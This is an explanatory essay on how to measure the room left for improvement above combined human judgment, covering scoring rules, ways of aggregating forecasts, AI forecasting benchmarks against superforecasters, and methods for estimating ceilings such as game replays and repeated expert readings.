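# How Much Room Is Left Above Combined Human Judgment: Measuring It in Forecasting, Markets, Games, Medicine and Science

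## What counts as room above human judgment

Combined human judgment is one answer formed from many people's answers by averaging, voting, discussion or trading. Examples include market prices, the median forecast of a panel and the agreed diagnosis of several doctors. In the summer of 2026, when AI forecasters had about matched the best people at putting probabilities on world events, a public dispute arose over how much anyone could improve on such answers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gave odds of about 70 to 30 that AI would far surpass the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, expected it to end up only slightly ahead.

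The dispute is about room, or headroom, which is the difference in score between a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is the particular combined human judgment against which someone compares a candidate, which may be a person, a team or a machine. The ceiling is the best expected score that any method could reach with a stated body of information. It usually falls short of a perfect record because of irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that the stated information leaves undetermined. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that people are already close to the ceiling in forecasting, in a passage that Alexander reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

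### Scoring a probability

Researchers in this field mostly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a log score of about −4.6, which can fall without limit as the forecaster's stated probability approaches 100%.

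Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that plain absolute error lacks this property, because a person who believes an event is 60% likely does best by stating 100%.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It is a weaker standard than accuracy, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing.

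Now suppose that an event has a true chance p and that a forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives the same result with p and q swapped. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible uncertainty, which is part of every forecaster's expected score. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error, the only part that skill can reduce.

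Take an event with a true chance of 80%, and a crowd that puts it at 70%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 80% | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| Crowd, 70% | 0.17 | −0.526 |
| Constant 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 |

The perfect forecast improves on a constant 50% forecast by 0.09 in Brier score. The crowd's forecast improves on the constant 50% by 0.08, which leaves 0.01 of room. An error of ten percentage points is large in ordinary terms, but the Brier score squares it, so by Hoessly's calculation it adds 0.01 to the score whatever the true chance is.

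A gap that small is also hard to detect. The perfect forecast scores 0.05 better than the crowd's when the event happens and 0.15 worse when it does not. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 independent questions of this kind.

The fraction captured depends on the starting point. If that is a simple statistical model that puts the event at 65%, with an expected score of 0.1825, the crowd has captured 0.0125 out of 0.0225, a little over half. The room is 0.01 whatever the starting point, which is a good reason to state it in units of the score.

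The formula also shows why even the best possible forecast rarely reaches the top of a published scale. ForecastBench is a continuing test of the probabilities that people and AI systems give to future events. On its index, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, as the research group Epoch AI explains. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) lists scores of 62.8 for ordinary people, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters, people certified by the Good Judgment organisation for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Harford rightly calls 68.9 a lot worse than omniscience, but not all of the 31 points above it are room for improvement. Leaving aside its adjustment for difficulty, the index equals 100 × (1 − √(Brier score)). On a set of questions like the worked case, the best possible forecast would therefore score 60 and the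 crowd 58.8.

Hoessly gives the same warning about the Brier score. In simulations with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167, and a score of exactly 0 would more likely come from an error than from a perfect model. Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable either. If the true chance moves from 10% to 20%, a perfect forecaster's expected score gets worse by 0.07, seven times the penalty for the crowd's mistake above.

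### A ceiling belongs to a body of information

So far, p has stood for "the true chance" of an event, as if each event had only one, but for most purposes a chance depends on what someone knows. Suppose there are many questions, half about events that are 80% likely on today's public facts and half about events that are 20% likely. A person who cannot tell the two groups apart can do no better than to say 50% every time, which gives perfect calibration and an expected Brier score of 0.25. A person who knows the public facts and uses them perfectly gets 0.16, and insiders who already know how each event will turn out get 0. Each score is the best that can be expected with that person's information.

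Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that under any strictly proper score, extra information never worsens the expected score of an ideal forecast, and improves it unless the forecast stays the same. Real forecasters can do worse with more information if they weigh it badly.

Under the log score, the most that information can improve on a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen equals the mutual information between the outcome and what Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, calls the "declared information set". Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the mixed set of questions it is 0.193, the difference between −0.693 and −0.500 in the table. Any loss beyond the irreducible part comes from the method. Catt adds that where the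 mutual information is close to zero, no method can materially improve on the base rate, so weak results there may not be the forecaster's fault.

Three bodies of information come up repeatedly. The first is the public facts available today. The second adds private facts, such as what the directors of two companies know about an unannounced merger. The third is a full record of the present state of the world, which nobody has. With that record, the ceiling on most questions would be much higher, though Astral Codex Ten notes that questions about quantum effects would stay unpredictable even in principle. Forecasters could therefore be near the limit for public facts but far from the limit for the full record, so people who disagree about how much room is left can both be right.

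A forecaster can gain an advantage from public facts that few people have read. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). For one tournament question, Preseen's system interpreted Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Anyone could have done this, but few human forecasters would have taken the time. This kind of advantage brings forecasts closer to the public-facts ceiling, whereas a leaked document raises the ceiling.

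However, nobody observes p. As Hoessly says of patients, we see only whether the event happened. The worked example stipulates its ceiling, but for real questions the ceiling has to be estimated.

### Beating an expert and beating a combination

Beating a typical expert, beating the best combination of experts, and reaching the ceiling are different achievements, though people often treat them as one. Suppose three experts put the event in the worked case at 50%, 70% and 90%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25, 0.17 and 0.17, an average of 0.197. The average of their forecasts is 70%, with an expected score of 0.17. This improvement of 0.027 equals the variance of the three forecasts, so the more the experts disagree, the more averaging gains over picking one of them at random. A candidate that forecasts 65% has an expected score of 0.1825, which is better than the average expert's score,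 worse than the combination's, and more than 0.02 from the ceiling. A headline that AI "beats experts" would be true of this candidate, but anyone who already had the combined forecast would have no reason to switch.

On ForecastBench, whether AI models beat people depends on which human forecasts they are compared with. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as AI models overtook it. The best model in that sample still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081. One reader commented on the article that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of many people. That comparison is unfair as a test of whether a model forecasts better than one person, but it is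 the right kind for testing whether a model offers anything that people together cannot already produce. The median may even be too weak an opponent for that purpose, since it is only one way to combine forecasts.

By July 2026 the gap had likely closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecaster median. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would turn up about 41% of the time. Parity here means that the data are not enough to establish that either side is better, which does not prove that they are equal. The comparison also rests on a statistical extrapolation, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on other questions.

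The forecasting site Metaculus compared AI bots more directly with its Pro forecasters, whom it chooses for their strong records on the site. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Ranked individually, though, four of the Pros finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by about 12 points per question, so a larger team can do much worse. When Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, "equal" was well supported, but whether they beat people depends on which people are compared and how their forecasts are combined.

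A candidate can even match a combination by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prediction-market prices in its prompts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this result, but the logical point holds regardless. A system that repeats a good market price will beat most individuals, but a reader who already has that price learns nothing new from it. Such a system lacks added information, which is the improvement in prediction from using a forecast together with the baseline instead of the baseline alone.

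### Why a small room can still matter

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the event in the worked case happens, and trades at the crowd's estimate, 70 cents. A buyer who knows that the true chance is 80% makes an average of 10 cents for every 70 cents spent, a return of 14%, from a room of 0.01. If the true chance is only 72%, the room is 0.0004, which hardly any test could detect, but the average return before fees is still almost 3% per bet. A bettor could make a living from that return over hundreds of bets. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) estimates that someone whose forecasts are consistently "a few percent better" than most could make billions on stock markets and millions on prediction markets. Large profits are therefore poor evidence of a large room.

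Decisions work differently because they have thresholds. If protection against a $100,000 loss costs $75,000, it is worth buying only when the loss is more than 75% likely. When the true probability is 80%, a manager who relies on the crowd's forecast of 70% goes without protection and loses $80,000 on average. A manager with the correct forecast buys it and is $5,000 better off on average. If the protection cost $20,000, both managers would buy it, and the better forecast would be worth nothing. The value of the last 0.01 therefore depends on where the threshold lies.

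Alexander guesses, from what he describes as partly napkin arithmetic, that when a market of skilled people puts 50% on an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI would on average put 54% to 62% on it. He finds this exciting because he usually knows the rough range already and consults a market to narrow it. De Neufville is less impressed by single numbers, because decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so.

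Given these definitions, the first step is to establish the baseline, because otherwise a win over a typical expert can be mistaken for a win over the combination. The second is to estimate the ceiling for a stated body of information, and the third is to test whether the candidate adds anything to the baseline. Conclusions about a whole field come last, because a tie between AI and people can mean either that the information holds nothing more or that neither side has yet found what remains.

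## Setting the baseline: how human judgments are combined

A candidate that beats a poor combination of people's answers may still do worse than a better combination of the same answers. Measuring the room left above combined human judgment therefore requires knowing how well combinations can perform and which methods of combining work best.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose three people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, and they say 80, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 900, which average about 467. The mean of the guesses is 106.7, with a squared error of only 44. The difference of 422 is the spread of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The same relation holds for any set of guesses:

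crowd error = average individual error − spread of the guesses.

This is because each person's error is the sum of two parts, the distance from the guess to the crowd's mean and the distance from that mean to the truth. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Across the group, the products cancel because the distances above the mean balance those below it, leaving only the spread of the guesses and the crowd's squared error. The forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% in the previous section are an example, with the Brier score as the squared error.

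The mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses, and sometimes it is smaller than the best guess's. Here the best guess, 110, has a squared error of 100, more than twice the mean's.

The identity does not imply that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) repeats the critics' point that the identity's three terms cannot vary independently. If the third person says 190 instead of 130, the spread grows fivefold, but the crowd's error rises from 44 to 711 because the individual errors grow even more.

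Averaging fails when people share an error. If all three use an instrument that reads 20 too high, they say 100, 130 and 150. The spread is still 422, but the crowd's error is again 711. Averaging also fails when people copy each other. If the second and third people repeat the first person's 80, the crowd's error is 400, the same as the first person's alone.

In most real crowds, people's errors are between independent and identical. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large on average and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25. The mean of n people's judgments then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.75/n times that of one person. This factor is 0.325 for ten people and approaches 0.25 as the crowd grows, the same as for four people with independent errors. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar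 levelling off in a forecasting tournament, where the gain from averaging untrained forecasters' predictions rose only slightly as the crowd grew from five people to 75.

### From a plain mean to a market price

The simplest choice is between the mean and the median. If the third person mistypes 130 as 1,300, the mean jumps to 497 but the median stays at 110. With probabilities, random errors also pull the mean towards 50%, because someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by 95. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that the median avoids this effect.

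For untrained forecasters a month before the outcome, Satopää and colleagues estimated that the plain mean improved the Brier score by 0.07 by cancelling random errors, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Dropping the most extreme forecasts removed most of the added bias, as did averaging on a scale where the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. The median is not always safer than the mean. For the language models Douven tested, the median scored 0.343 and the mean 0.313, where lower is better.

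Another option is to give some people more weight. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of each step. In it, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions about world politics. Each trader had to state a probability before placing an order, so the same people, looking at the same screen, produced both a market price and a set of stated beliefs. The published scores use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves them.

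| Combination | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of all stated beliefs | 0.1415 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% | 0.1245 |
| The same, weighted mainly by past accuracy | 0.1085 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.1050 |
| Market price | 0.1135 |
| Mean of the market price and the fully processed beliefs | 0.1050 |

A better way of combining the stated beliefs cut their error by a quarter without any new information about the questions. A candidate with a score of 0.12 would beat the plain mean of these people's beliefs but lose to both their market and the algorithm's combination of their beliefs. The researchers fixed the algorithm's settings on an earlier year's data. Tuning them on the test questions would have made the baseline look stronger than it is.

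Weighting the best forecasters very heavily is close to selecting only those few. Dana and colleagues gave the worst forecaster a weight of 0.1 and the best a weight of 1, then raised the weights to the fourth power, so the best counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. But a small group cancels fewer random errors, and a short record may reflect luck. The psychologist Pavel Atanasov, who worked on these experiments, writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a record of about twenty questions was enough to improve the combined forecast.

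People can also talk before they answer. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm from 2011 to 2015, randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reports average Brier scores of 0.19 for trained forecasters working alone and 0.14 for those in teams. These are individual members' scores, before anyone averaged their forecasts. The organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary committee, where discussion can spread one person's mistake to everyone.

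A market price combines judgments through trade. Anyone who thinks a contract is too cheap can buy it, which pushes the price up. Traders who are often right gain money, which gives them more influence over the price. Traders' influence is therefore very unequal. In the experiment of Dana and colleagues, the ten most active traders placed about a third of all orders. *Predicting replicability* (2021) compared market prices with survey averages on 103 attempts to repeat published scientific findings. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the studies, and survey averages for 66%.

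Market prices are less accurate forecasts where few people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market forecast of the 2024 US presidential race was more accurate nationally than every model built on opinion polls. Markets for individual House districts on the Kalshi exchange were less accurate; they ran for only six days and drew little money.

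### Markets against polls of forecasters

The first large, long-running experiment to compare markets with other ways of combining forecasts used volunteers from the Good Judgment Project. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. The experiment randomly assigned them to a market, which ranked traders by earnings, or to a "prediction poll", in which forecasters state probabilities and receive Brier scores. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams of up to 15. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, each season lasted ten months and the comparison left out superforecasters, whom the organisers had moved to a separate group.

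In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain mean of the polls. But the team polls beat the market, by 10% to 20% according to Atanasov's article, when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the result for its usual errors. Their lead was largest early in long-running questions.

Dana and colleagues found the same pattern within a single group of people. Stated beliefs did better than prices when the outcome was months away or when buyers and sellers were far apart on price, while prices did better just before the outcome in busy markets. The cause remains unclear. The data did not support either of two possible explanations, that traders dislike tying up funds for months or that early orders go unmatched and so never affect the price.

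This result is limited evidence against markets in general, because the winning polls had discussion and a tuned algorithm, and the traders had neither. The market also had hundreds of traders competing for a ranking, and Atanasov notes that the experiment could not show whether thousands of traders with real money at stake would have done better. The price is therefore still a reasonable baseline for a large and busy market, but a processed poll is probably a stronger one for a thin market or a distant event.

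### Why a plain average is too cautious

Suppose ten people each think an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each then sees a clue that moves them to 60%. The average of their forecasts is 60%. But if the ten clues are independent, that is much too low. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, so each independent clue multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten of them give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If instead all ten people read the same report, there is only one clue and 60% is right.

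Ten clues rarely all agree, so it helps to average over every pattern that could occur. If each clue points the right way 60% of the time, one person has an expected Brier score of 0.24. The plain average of ten people scores 0.231, and pooling all their evidence scores 0.174. The average leaves 0.057 of room, nearly six times as much as in the previous section's worked case, even though the group already has all the information it needs to reach 0.174.

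"Extremizing" is the usual remedy, and it means pushing the average away from 50%. A common formula replaces the average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 1 nothing changes. With a = 2, the value Dana and colleagues used, 60% becomes 69%, and with a = 10 it becomes 98%. The right value depends on how far people's evidence overlaps, which an outsider usually cannot see. If all ten people had read the same report, for example, moving from 60% to 98% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.39, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

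If a correction to a crowd's forecasts works on past questions, that suggests there is room to improve on the crowd. Suppose that events to which a crowd gave 60% happened 80% of the time. Anyone with those records could say 80% whenever the crowd says 60%, and would improve the expected Brier score by 0.04 on such questions without knowing anything about the events. Baron and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Random errors pull forecasts towards 50%, and each person leaves out the evidence behind everyone else's estimate. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the second point more formally, arguing that a weighted average does not behave as if it collects the forecasters' information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) note that combined forecasts often improve when they are allowed to fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, as 98% does when everyone says 60%. They take this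 as evidence that forecasters disagree largely because they know different things.

The gain from extremizing is a minimum estimate of the room left for improvement, because one fixed value of a applies the same correction whether people had separate evidence or had all read the same report. Even when extremizing gives no gain, there may be room left. In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, extremizing did not improve the market prices, which suggests that trading had already made this correction, but combining the prices with the traders' stated beliefs did improve them (p = 0.004).

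Pushing the average away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose such events have a base rate of 10%, meaning they usually happen 10% of the time, and three people each have independent evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Combining their evidence gives 86%, while the formula with a = 2 gives 16%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore measures extremeness from the base rate. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, most often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that the factor gives an analyst one more number to adjust, which is another reason to set it using earlier questions.

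### What made superforecasters better

Averaging cancels some kinds of error but not others, so its benefit depends on which kinds a crowd makes. Satopää and colleagues (2021) split forecasting error into bias, information and noise, and illustrate them with a game in which forecasters state the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

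A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This is information, and the expected score improves to 0.125. A forecaster who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. This is bias, and the score worsens to about 0.2. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but these forecasts have nothing to do with the outcome. This is noise, and the score worsens to 0.25.

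In the full model, the sum of many signals, each pushing for or against an event, decides whether it happens. Forecasters pick up some of these signals along with irrelevant ones. Information is the covariance between a forecaster's reading of the signals and the sum that decides the event, on a scale where 0 is ignorance and 1 is omniscience. Bias is a consistent tilt in that reading, and noise is variation in it that is unrelated to the outcome. The researchers fitted the model to forecasts that Good Judgment Project participants made 30 days before the outcome. Because the effect of each component depends on the other two, they changed the components one at a time in all six possible orders and averaged the results.

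| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Cut in the untrained group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is best) | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information (1 is best) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise (0 is best) | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

The two groups' actual Brier scores were 0.19 and 0.08. About half of the improvement that the model explains came from lower noise, about a third from lower bias and less than a fifth from better information. Lower noise also accounted for about half when the comparison group was ordinary trained teams. The researchers conclude that the superforecasters' advantage came more from discipline than from reading the news unusually well.

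Two features of the study limit that conclusion. Superforecasters were selected for their good scores, so the comparison describes a selected group, not the effect of a treatment. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, so "noise" includes a habit of saying 95% when 80% would be right, as well as random variation.

The follow-up study in 2022 applied the same model to ways of combining forecasts. Plain averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets also reduced bias, and they gathered more of the information scattered among forecasters than any other method tested. The choice of method hardly mattered for superforecasters. Until shortly before the outcome, a plain average of their forecasts did as well as methods that had learned from past results. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may have little useful public information left to add. Their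 data can show that superforecasters shared most of what they knew, but not whether they had all missed the same facts.

### Crowds of language models

Candidates are often combinations too, because developers can cheaply put the same question to many language models. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 94 questions from Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. The questions resolved after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access. The plain mean scored 0.313, and a weighted combination, with weights learned from 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. A formula that used only two of the models scored 0.243, so the other 13 added almost nothing.

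The likely reason is that the models share errors. The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the rest, and were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of them would be only as useful as two independent ones. The Metaculus contest in the previous section is consistent with this, since the team of all 274 bots did much worse against the Pros than the team of the ten best.

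A constant 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 in Douven's study, better than the mean of the 15 models and only slightly worse than the learned combination. The two-model formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so much of its success probably comes from avoiding confident mistakes.

A plateau of this kind doesn't mark the ceiling either. Adding more models of the same kind does little, but the people trading on Manifold were already doing much better by the date the newest model's training data ended. Over a larger set of 208 questions, the models' mean had about twice the Brier score of the Manifold price on that date.

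### Baselines that are too weak

The easiest way to weaken a baseline is to use one expert's score, or the average of several experts' scores, when the experts' answers could have been combined and scored instead. For example, a single doctor is a weak baseline if the study could have asked a panel.

Using a panel without its usual help also weakens the baseline. On 191 questions in the Good Judgment Project, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A tutorial on probability brought the score to 0.19, and teamwork to 0.14. A candidate that scored 0.17 would therefore beat the first two groups and lose to the third. Rushed or outdated answers also weaken the baseline. In an experiment by Dana and colleagues, dropping the oldest 80% of the forecasts alone improved the score by 0.017. ForecastBench's comparison with superforecasters still relies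 on forecasts they made in 2024.

The human panel also needs the same tools as the candidate. If a system can search the web and read documents in forty languages while the panel works from memory, the test measures access to information as well as skill. A win would still matter to someone whose only alternative was that panel, but it would be weak evidence of how the system compares with people who have the same search engine and translation software.

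The same mistake can also overstate the human advantage. The final Manifold price scored 0.098 on Douven's 208 questions, against 0.266 for the models' mean, but by then the traders had seen months of news that came after the models' training data. Matching the dates reduced the ratio of the models' score to the market's from 2.7 to about 2.

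## Estimating the ceiling

Besides a strong baseline, a study needs an estimate of the ceiling, the best score anyone could expect. Four kinds of evidence help. An exact solution gives the ceiling itself, and replaying a simulated world approximates it. Repeating a measurement gives an upper bound on it. A method that beats the baseline shows only that the ceiling is at least as high as that method's score. A higher ceiling means a better achievable score, which for the Brier score is a lower number.

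### Solving the problem exactly

Suppose two evenly matched players are racing to three points and one leads 2–1. She wins the next point half the time, and if she loses it, she wins the decider half the time, so her chance of winning the match is 75%. The best possible expected Brier score for a forecast made at 2–1 is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. A crowd that puts her chance at 65% could improve its expected score by 0.01.

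An exact calculation of the ceiling has no sampling error, but it requires a complete list of what can happen and the chance of each step. Card and dice problems often come with this list, and computers have worked through every position of a few simple games. But each extra step multiplies the number of branches, and nobody can write the list for a war or an election. The usual mistakes are a missing rule or a faulty program, which a second, independently written program will generally expose.

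### Replaying a simulated world

When a computer game is too complicated to solve, researchers can still estimate the ceiling by replaying it many times from the same saved position. Suppose they save a strategy game at turn 60, restart it 100 times with different random numbers, and find two civilisations at war by turn 120 in 62 of the replays. The estimated chance of war is 62%, which gives a best expected Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. This is slightly too low, because the 62% comes from the same replays that supply the outcomes. Multiplying by 100/99 corrects it to 0.238. A crowd that said 50% would score 0.25, so its estimated room for improvement is 0.012.

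The correction matters more when there are few replays. If the true chance of war is 62%, eight replays give an uncorrected figure of 0.206 on average, so the crowd appears to have 0.044 of room to improve instead of 0.014. Even after 100 replays of a single position, the true chance could still be anywhere from about 52% to 72%, which puts the ceiling between 0.25 and 0.20. Averaging over many saved positions narrows this range.

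The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use this method with Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The games contain hidden information and sudden shocks such as war and conquest (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026). In the current version of the test (Lee, Merrill and Karger, *ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026), forecasters receive a written report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The game then continues once, and forecasts are scored against that single result. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose next continuing the game from the same position many times and scoring forecasts against how often each event happens. Alexander points out that researchers can also load an old save, change one thing and measure its effect.

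Replays would help interpret results the institute already has. The average Brier score of nine AI models worsened from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead. Some of the error at 210 turns must come from bad forecasting, since a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. How much of the rest comes from randomness in the game can't be determined from a single continuation.

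*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ceiling by running eight new continuations from each of 92 saved positions in a modified version of Freeciv, with a correction for the small number of continuations. This ceiling assumes complete knowledge of the saved position and the game's rules, but not of future random draws. For probabilities of events, the ceiling's Brier score was 0.108 better than that of a forecast that just states how often such events happen. The best of eleven language models improved on that forecast by 0.025. For quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities, the ceiling was 0.68 and the best model scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 means extending the recent trend and 1 is perfect.

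These large gaps may overstate how much the models could improve, because the ceiling assumes access to the whole game file, while the models saw only written reports. Suppose one report fits two hidden situations equally well, one leading to war 90% of the time and the other 34% of the time. Someone who can see which situation holds has an average expected score of 0.157. Someone who has only the report can do no better than to forecast 62%, which has an expected score of 0.236. No reader of the report can close that difference of about 0.08.

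When Li and colleagues limited the reports to what one civilisation could see, the best model's score on quantities fell to 0.22, while the ceiling stayed at 0.68 because it was still calculated from the whole file. They argue that the shortfall lies in the models, citing an "expert" reference that read the same reports, a language model with a manual of the game and extra tools. It was far better than the unaided models at working out a world's hidden rules, but no better than the best of them at forecasting events with either kind of report. On quantities, it matched the best unaided model with the full reports and beat it with the limited ones, by 0.29 to 0.22. Replay therefore gives only an upper limit on the ceiling for readers of the reports, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

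Faulty replays sometimes produce impossible estimates. In Li and colleagues' first runs, which saved the game every ten turns, the estimated ceiling for one type of event, a treasury falling to zero, was −0.43. That is worse than forecasting the base rate, which is impossible for a true ceiling. The saves had missed brief bankruptcies, and saving every turn raised the estimate to +0.29. Reloading a game also made the computer players reconsider their form of government, which changed how often governments fell. One check is to rank the original game among its replays. If the replays are faithful, its average rank should be in the middle, and here it was.

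A harder problem is that a simulator is simpler than the world. In the standard version of Freeciv, wars rarely ended, so a forecaster could have done well by assuming that they would continue. Li and colleagues changed the program to allow ceasefires. Each such choice changes how predictable the game is, so a ceiling measured in Freeciv applies only to Freeciv. Rankings of models may carry over to the real world better than ceilings do. Across 30 models, scores in the institute's version had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The game also has no good human baseline yet. In a pilot with ten people, the crowd's average forecast did about as well as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

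### Measuring the same thing twice

Many tests score forecasts against a human verdict, and verdicts vary. Suppose a clinic shows a doctor the same 1,000 scans twice, a month apart, and she changes her verdict on 180 of them. For each scan, there is some chance c that she will say "disease" on a given day. Two independent readings of that scan differ with probability 2c(1 − c), and the best expected Brier score for predicting one reading is half that, c(1 − c). The 18% disagreement rate therefore means that no method working from the scans alone can expect a Brier score below 0.09 when predicting her verdict on a given day.

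Suppose a radiologist gives yes-or-no verdicts on the same 1,000 scans twice, and her verdict changes on 180 of them. This inconsistency limits how often a prediction can match her. If she is equally unsure about every scan, with a 10% chance each time of departing from her usual verdict, the best possible match rate is 90%. If 360 of the scans are coin tosses for her and she is certain about the other 640, it is 82%. Any other mixture gives a limit between these two.

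This method gives an upper limit on the score, which a candidate with less information than the doctor may not be able to reach. It assumes that her two readings are independent and that the case has not changed between them. If she remembers some of the scans, she will disagree with herself too rarely and the limit will be too high. Repeating the test after different intervals would help to detect this, since memories fade. The limit also applies only to predicting her verdict, so when a doctor's or a panel's verdict is used as the correct answer, a machine loses points for being right where the humans are wrong.

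When many people judge each case, researchers usually split them at random into two halves and check how well the halves' averages agree. The correlation between halves understates the reliability of the full group, so a standard correction turns a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r). *VIPBench* (2026), which tests whether software judges voices as people do, uses listeners' opinions on whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Its corrected figure was 0.705, which means that about 70% of the variation between pairs of recordings was real and the rest was chance variation between listeners. A model can't be expected to explain more than that 70%. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains, or about 0.84 here. A model with a correlation of 0.8 would therefore still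 be below the ceiling, even though 0.8 is higher than 0.705.

Reliability can be low because the items being judged barely differ, even when people aren't erratic. In *VIPBench*, the pairs taken from a single recording had low reliability despite having about 37 judgments each, almost as many as any other type. Listeners gave all these pairs nearly the same score, so there was little real variation between pairs to compare with chance variation.

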